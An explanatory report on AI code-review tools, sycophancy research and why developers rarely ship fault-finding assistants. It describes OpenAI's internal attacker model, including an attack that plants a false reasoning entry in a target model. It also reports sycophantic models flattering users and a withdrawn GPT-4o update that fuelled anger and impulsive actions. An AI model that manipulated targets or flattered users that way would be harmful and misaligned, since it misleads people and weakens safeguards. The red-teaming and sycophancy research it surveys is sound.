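Vendors' own rankings are unreliable. CodeAnt AI's *AI Code Review* notes that until March 2026 most published comparisons came from vendors, and each vendor's own tool won. The page then reports that CodeAnt AI came third in a new benchmark from another company, Martian. But Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*, also from a vendor, points out that part of Martian's benchmark and the tests of two competitors all come from the same collection of 50 pull requests, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

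In *CR-Bench-v2*, a more independent test, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced real bugs in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They then gave 174 of these pull requests to nine reviewing systems and counted how often each system reported the known bug. Eight were general models with review instructions, and the ninth was Gemini Code Assist.

The best systems found about a third of the bugs, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Each project had accepted the faulty change after its own checks missed the bug, so a third is a better result than it sounds. The two strongest models did better on serious bugs. GPT-5.2, for example, found 46% of the high-severity bugs and 27% of the medium ones.

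All four models tested had a higher detection rate when they criticised and revised their own reviews, although the gain for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. With this procedure, GPT-5.2 found about four times as many known bugs as Google's commercial reviewer. A general model with good instructions can therefore beat a commercial product, but the test did not include a model trained specially for review.

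Gemini Code Assist scored much better on usefulness. AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, counting sound style suggestions as well as bug reports. A team that tested only whether the comments were helpful could easily miss how few bugs the product caught. The judging is also uncertain. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments from one system, agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

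*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) instead measured AI reviewers against problems that human reviewers had raised. The researchers turned each problem into an automated test. A coding agent then revised the program using only the AI reviewer's comments, and the reviewer succeeded if the new version passed. The tools tested, including Codex, Claude Code and Devin Review, identified about 40% of the problems. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), that was the combined result of four tools, and Codex alone passed 20.1% of the tests.

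This method doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of each comment, but the coding agent may fail to carry out good advice. The method also gives no credit for a real bug that the human reviewers missed. Vaughan argues that the tools often look for different things than people do, since 84% of the tools' comments were useful.

### How often developers act on the comments

Studies of everyday use report very different results, largely because they count different things as success. The table also gives the rate for human reviewers where a study measured it.

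| Study | Comments studied | What counted as success | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* | Copilot's | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% | – |
| The same study | Codex's | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | CodeRabbit's, if a developer replied | The developer accepted the comment | 36.4% | – |
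| Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Comments on human-written code | A related change stayed in the final code | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| The same study | Comments that proposed specific code | The proposed code was adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

Copilot's 72.9% does not show that it is more accurate than Codex, because someone can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything. The tools also comment on different matters, and agreeing to reword a code comment is easier than confirming a bug. Functional defects accounted for 89% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18% of Copilot's, many of which concerned documentation or other ways to write the code.

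An unresolved comment isn't necessarily a bad one either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice. In another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the reviewer was wrong. They give December 2023 as the cut-off for the pull requests, which is before Copilot's reviewer existed, so their dates are doubtful and it is unclear which versions of the tools they measured.

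The CodeRabbit study comes closer to measuring false alarms. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they replied to, and accepted or discussed the rest. They rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional defects as invalid, which could mean false, redundant or outside the scope of the change. But fewer than a tenth of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply. A developer who agrees may fix the bug without answering, so the true rejection rate could be much lower.

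Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject. The best model scored 76% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A company could use such a model to remove weak comments before anyone sees them, at the risk of removing unpopular but correct ones.

AI review tools look worst when compared with human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review discussions in 300 projects, ending in November 2025. Developers adopted code proposed by people more than three times as often as code proposed by AI reviewers. The AI suggestions they did adopt tended to increase the program's length and complexity more than human suggestions did. Courtesy or authority may explain some of the gap, since a colleague is harder to ignore than a program. Newer AI reviewers may also do better.

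### When people trust a clean review

A reviewer with few false alarms is pleasant to use, but developers may take the absence of comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI had already begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way, although the number of bugs getting through was not yet a prominent problem.

Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug, and that human reviewers working alone catch half of them, so 10 get through. An AI reviewer that finds about a third of the bugs catches 7 and leaves 13. If people keep reviewing carefully and catch half of the rest, only 6 or 7 get through. If they stop reading changes that the AI has passed, all 13 get through, which is 3 more than before the team had the tool, even though every bug the tool reported was real.

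Human reviewers also ask about the purpose of a change, which can reveal that correct code solves the wrong problem. AI reviewers rarely do this. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, while more than 95% of the AI comments concerned defects or improvements.

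Anthropic's reviewer leaves approval to people. It always posts a neutral result on GitHub, which doesn't block a change or declare it safe. Customers can write a rule that blocks changes with serious findings. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use these tools to assist human reviewers, not to decide which changes to accept.

Relying on a clean review becomes riskier if the model that writes the code learns what the reviewer overlooks. Trębacz raised this concern about Codex, where the same underlying model writes and reviews code. OpenAI has no direct measure of this, so it compares Codex-written code with human-written code by how often the reviewer finds problems that authors act on.

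## Why are fault-finding models rarely offered as general assistants?

OpenAI has said it keeps its attacker model private to keep the model's skills away from hostile users. No developer appears to have said why it doesn't offer a critic or a debater as an everyday assistant, so the following explanations are inferences from what developers do and what researchers have measured. People may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Criticism may also suit code better than it suits most conversations, and ordinary assistants may already criticise well enough when someone asks.

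### What people prefer in the moment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on users' preferences in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, using only posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

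Three experiments then tested how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

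| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, repeated (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Approving replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but people rated those replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving model 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues infer that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, though no developer has said so.

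The experiments in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues show that people prefer approval to blanket disapproval, but not that they would reject a good critic. For the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and another to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified, even if the user had behaved well. The experiments had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. The preference for approval was also mild. A gap of 0.46 points, or 9%, implies that the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality.

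People also had trouble recognising flattery. Participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. Someone who wants a frank opinion may believe they are already getting one and see no need for a separate critic.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Users' approval can influence a launch, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well.

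OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later said the decision to launch was wrong, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

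When OpenAI explained a bad update, it acknowledged that it had put users' reactions ahead of its testers' doubts. This is the closest a developer has come to confirming that users' approval works against frankness, although OpenAI was not explaining why its products don't include fault-finding models.

The episode also shows the limits of the explanation. Users in the small test liked the update, but the full release drew a public backlash. People may enjoy an agreeable reply when they read it but object to the same behaviour after several days or after seeing how it affects others. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings after a single conversation, so their results can't show whether people would still prefer approval after a month.

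Removing approval from the reward would not necessarily produce a frank assistant either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through three families of models whose developers had published the training data and intermediate versions. The sycophancy arose mainly while the models were learning to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on people's preferences. Commercial models may differ, but a developer who wanted a less agreeable assistant might have to change those earlier stages too.

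### The cost of a warm manner

Developers say they want their assistants to be pleasant. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) cites OpenAI's aim of an "empathetic" and "engaging" model and Anthropic's aim of a "warm relationship" with users, then tests whether a warm manner affects accuracy.

The researchers took 3,667 real messages to chatbots, along with the replies, and had each reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies. The models then answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

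Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models rose to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without any personal remarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had mainly changed how they answered people.

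Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Training can therefore make a model blunter without making it much less accurate, so technical difficulty is probably not why blunt assistants are rare.

Later work suggests that a pleasant manner encourages sycophancy more in some models than in others. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 small and medium-sized models play characters who were more or less agreeable. More agreeable characters tended to be more sycophantic, but the effect was much stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, than in GPT-OSS 20B.

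The evidence makes it plausible that developers favour agreeable assistants because users prefer agreement. Nobody has tested this directly by offering the public both an assistant and a well-trained critic and recording which one people keep using.

### Criticism needs something to criticise

A code critic has a program to examine and can judge it against what the program is supposed to do. That made code a convenient subject for CriticGPT, but OpenAI has not said that other subjects are unsuitable for a critic, so this second explanation is also an inference.

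A business plan has an object, but only part of it has a clear standard. Imagine that someone wants to leave her job to run a coffee cart. Her plan assumes 200 cups a day at $4 each, 250 days a year, and gives the expected revenue as $250,000. A critic could raise four objections:

| Objection | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The revenue figure is $50,000 too high | Multiplication: 200 × 4 × 250 = 200,000 |
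| The budget leaves out the cost of a street-trading permit | The city's rules and fees |
| Nobody will sell 200 cups a day at that spot | Sales at similar carts, or a trial |
| She shouldn't give up a secure job | Her savings, her other options and how much risk she is willing to take |

The first objection is as easy to check as a bug. The second takes a little research, and the third may stay uncertain until the cart opens. The last depends on her own choice and on facts about her life missing from the plan. A critic rewarded for catching arithmetic mistakes might do well on the first objection but learn nothing about the last. Training it on all four would require a person or another model to judge the harder ones, and the critic might then learn to sound shrewd to that judge without being right.

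A request for emotional support may not include a plan, an argument or anything else to evaluate. Suppose a man writes, "My father died in March and I still haven't cleared out his flat. I feel useless." There is no correct date by which to clear a flat, so a model trained to find faults would have little to criticize except the man himself. It might tell him that he has waited too long, which would be cruel and impossible to prove or disprove.

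Rewarding a model for contradicting people wouldn't solve this problem, because contradiction can also be flattering. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies, "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but still tells them what they probably want to hear. A user who is right about having made a mistake would be better off with a model that agreed.

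Emotional conversations can contain claims that need correcting. If the grieving man added that he had stopped taking his heart medicine because he felt fine without it, a good assistant would tell him that stopping could be dangerous. Warm models made the most extra errors when users were sad, so an assistant needs to be able to correct people here too. But it has to recognise the one sentence that needs an objection, which is a different skill from finding as many faults as possible.

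The lack of a standard explains why a pure critic would make a poor companion. It explains less well why there is no popular critic for business plans, essays or household budgets, where the model would have something specific to examine and at least some faults could be checked. Such critics could be useful, although false alarms would waste people's time, as they do in code review.

### Why GPT-Red stays inside OpenAI

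OpenAI has explained why it keeps GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, separate from the models it deploys. It says this keeps the malicious capabilities it trained into GPT-Red "out of the hands of adversarial actors". The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reported that the company calls the model too dangerous to let anyone else near it, but OpenAI's own announcement is less strongly worded.

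There is a good case for not releasing GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that it could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, more than 90% of a set of its strongest attacks worked against GPT-5, and just under 23% still worked against GPT-5.6, which had been trained to resist such attacks. Products built on older models, or on other companies' models, may have no comparable protection. If OpenAI released GPT-Red for download, it could not undo the release.

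OpenAI's researchers also argue that outsiders would struggle to build an equivalent. They told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on the model for more than a year, with the computing resources of a very rich company. If they are right, keeping the model private denies most criminals a tool they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

However, keeping the model secret doesn't prevent others from finding similar attacks. OpenAI had presented one of GPT-Red's attacks as new. It plants a false entry in the target's private reasoning, so that the target acts as if it has already checked something. After MIT Technology Review published its article, an independent team reported that it had found a very similar attack at around the same time. The team had used it in a winning entry to a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its version before the team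 first wrote about theirs, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

Other companies have published methods for training attacker models, and OpenAI found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 with suitable instructions did about as well as GPT-Red on easier targets. A capable adversary therefore has alternatives to GPT-Red, though they are probably weaker.

Withholding GPT-Red mainly hurts outside researchers. They can't repeat OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human testers, check how well GPT-5.6 resists new attacks from the model that helped to train it, or use GPT-Red to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. Small companies can't use it to test their own agents. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked promising and that it would be useful to know where human testing is most needed. Outsiders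 will struggle to work that out if they can't see which attacks GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI could recover some of these benefits without a public release by letting approved researchers send GPT-Red's attacks to a chosen target while keeping the model on its own computers, or by publishing old attacks once developers have had time to respond. Its test on Andon Labs' vending machine agent was a small step in this direction, because it revealed weaknesses in another company's product. But OpenAI describes its automated attackers as internal-only.

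Concern about misuse doesn't explain the absence of general critics. OpenAI offers the public a code reviewer, even though one that finds a security hole could help an intruder as well as the program's owner. An attacker model's special skill is writing text that makes other models misbehave, so few people would want one as an everyday assistant even if misuse weren't a concern.

### Criticism on request

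Perhaps developers don't sell a separate critic because the ordinary assistant can do the job. Trębacz and colleagues state that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer "are the same underlying model with different tasks". They are describing how Codex works, not explaining the lack of a separate critic, but their description shows that a company can train a model to find faults and sell that ability as part of a general product.

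This arrangement lets the company run one model instead of two, and users don't have to know in advance which one they need. General models with good instructions have also done well as code reviewers, although OpenAI's special training reduced false alarms further.

Criticism on request only helps users who ask for it, and people who mistake an assistant's approval for an objective opinion have no reason to ask. A request for criticism also indicates what would please the user. If someone asks for ten problems with a sound plan, a compliant assistant may list ten, just as some detailed review prompts make models report errors in correct code.

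Users have tried various ways to get less sycophantic answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy, about 8% of which concerned custom instructions for reducing it. Some users worded their questions neutrally, so that the model couldn't tell which answer they hoped for. Others wrote in a cold, technical tone, or gave the model a list of phrases with which to begin its replies. Some switched from ChatGPT to chatbots that seemed more direct. These reports don't establish which methods work.

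### Does a blunter setting change the answer or only the tone?

OpenAI also lets people choose ChatGPT's style. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, the company argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default couldn't suit every preference among the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. In late 2025 it added styles called Professional, Candid and Quirky. Separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm followed in December, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*.

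By September 2026, ChatGPT offered a default personality and six others: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI recommends Candid for "gut checks on plans, drafts, or decisions where sugarcoating would get in the way", and says it will point out risks and gaps. Cynical is sarcastic but meant to be helpful. OpenAI says a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates and doesn't change what it can do.

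That leaves some doubt about whether Candid would tell the owner of the coffee cart about a flaw that the default style would leave out. OpenAI's published examples don't settle it, because no user in them states a false belief or submits flawed work, which is where sycophancy would show. Asked whether ants farm fungi, all the styles answer yes. When someone who has waited an hour for a reply to a message asks whether they are overthinking it, the styles differ in sympathy and sarcasm but give much the same advice.

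There appears to be no published test of whether these styles reduce sycophancy. Related experiments give mixed clues:

- Cheng and colleagues wrote the same approving and disapproving replies in both a warm and a machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how far a reply changed people's view of their own behaviour. A cooler tone therefore won't help if the model still approves of everything.
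- Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm could raise error rates without any retraining, though less consistently than warmth training did. Instructions about manner can therefore affect content, but the researchers didn't test whether instructions to be cold reduce errors.
- *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that giving a model an explicit character may make it less sycophantic than a generic prompt does, but only in some models.

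Other features may also weaken a chosen style. OpenAI warns that saved memories, the details ChatGPT keeps about a user, can override parts of a personality. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles based on such memories were associated with more agreement in several models, though not in GPT-5.1. A user could select Candid and still get an assistant that repeats the opinions they expressed in earlier conversations.

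Researchers could use a fairly simple test to check whether Candid changes more than the tone. They would give every style the same plans, some sound and some with a known flaw, and have the user sound equally confident about all of them. Candid would pass if it reported more of the real flaws than the other styles without inventing more false ones.

### The case for disagreeable assistants

Some researchers think developers are wrong to avoid unpleasant assistants. *Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) argues that commercial assistants have become servile, and that people sometimes benefit from confrontational, dismissive or rude systems. It points out that sport, therapy and education all use discomfort for a purpose, and that video games have long given players an artificial opponent. It attributes assistants' agreeableness partly to RLHF, which tends to reward the reply that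 feels most comfortable at the time.

Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of antagonism, in which a system competes against the user, argues against the user's ideas or values, or attacks the user personally. Only the second kind resembles a critic. The possible benefits of antagonism they describe include stronger arguments, greater resilience and a push to change bad habits.

The researchers' evidence is exploratory. They began by prompting existing models themselves. One prompt, called "Debbie Downer", told the model to criticise any idea harshly, and one researcher found it so useful for brainstorming that they kept using it at work. Another researcher described a personal difficulty and was told dismissively, in effect, that they had better things to do. The researcher put down the phone and turned to something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions,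 which kept the researcher engaged without relieving any distress.

In the trials, one of the researchers also received clearly harmful advice from a Llama 2 model: "quitting smoking is a stupid idea". The tone was right for an antagonist, but the advice was terrible because the model opposed the user's plan regardless of whether the plan was good.

Next, the researchers held a two-hour workshop in which 17 people designed imaginary antagonistic products. One would intervene when its owner was about to overspend on a takeaway, and another would give brutally honest feedback at work. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and their own contacts, and most had a background in computer science. They collected ideas and concerns but did not measure whether anyone benefited from such a system.

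Cai and colleagues want users to agree to hostility beforehand rather than meet it by default. They also want the system to consider the situation and the user's state of mind, and they want a framing, such as a role-play, that makes the purpose clear. These conditions suit a tool that someone opens for a particular task, such as a code reviewer, much better than a general assistant.

### Opposition as an assigned role

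A devil's advocate's job is to argue against a position, whatever their own view. Researchers have given this job to language models in group decisions, where people may keep quiet to avoid conflict.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put 48 people into groups of four, each with three seniors in the majority and one junior in the minority. The seniors later rated the junior's attitude and teamwork, and their ratings determined how the group split extra rewards, so the junior had a reason to go along with them. Every group held one ordinary discussion and one in which an AI system posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Software can voice an unpopular view without risking a bad rating, which is a reason to give it this role instead of the junior.

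*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a more tightly controlled devil's advocate for groups choosing between job applicants. The model had to identify the group's current favourite and argue for a rival in no more than 75 words. It could discuss only factual differences, and could not invent anything about the applicants or suggest which qualities mattered most. These rules give the model a specific choice to challenge and a standard for its objections, and leave the final judgement to people. But the rules also barred the model from revealing what type of intervention it was making, so a participant might mistake an assigned objection for the model's own assessment. Cai and colleagues' framing condition should prevent this kind of confusion.

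Both experiments tested groups making a shared decision, so they can't show how one person would fare with a private assistant that constantly opposed them. The study of COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues is a better guide to the effect on individuals. In that study, many people gave up a right answer after hearing only an AI that argued against it. An assistant that always disagreed would put its users in that position whenever they were right.

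### Disagreeing with a reason

An assistant that always disagrees, like a critic that rejects every answer, doesn't help the user judge whether a claim is true. A useful assistant must respond differently to true and false claims. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes such an assistant as an "objective" persona, instructed to put accuracy and independent judgement ahead of unnecessary agreement.

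Training against sycophancy can easily teach a model to distrust users even when they are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gave models valid information from the user on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. Models trained on examples of resisting the user accepted the information only 27.4–46.7% of the time.

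Asking one of the models, Llama 2, to reason step by step raised its acceptance of valid information to 75.2%, but did little to stop it from accepting false information. Models trained with the paper's own method, SMART, which rewards a model for how it reasons towards an answer, accepted 64.8–79.6% of valid corrections and resisted false ones well.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests two behaviours separately. After the model answers a question, the user either pushes back without giving a reason or offers real evidence. A good model keeps its answer in the first case and reconsiders it in the second. Common methods for reducing sycophancy often improved one behaviour at the expense of the other, even when the training aimed to improve both.

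The cause may lie partly inside the models. The two behaviours depended on some of the same components, so suppressing one tended to suppress the other. Trying to adjust them separately brought modest gains in some models, but the paper treats reliable separation as an unsolved problem.

Careful choice of training examples can at least keep a fault-finding model from learning to disagree with everything. For an experiment in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), researchers trained two small models on factual questions in which the user proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. Each question appeared once with a wrong answer, where the preferred reply corrected the user, and once with the right answer, where the preferred reply agreed. Without the second kind of example, a model could have scored perfectly by always disagreeing.
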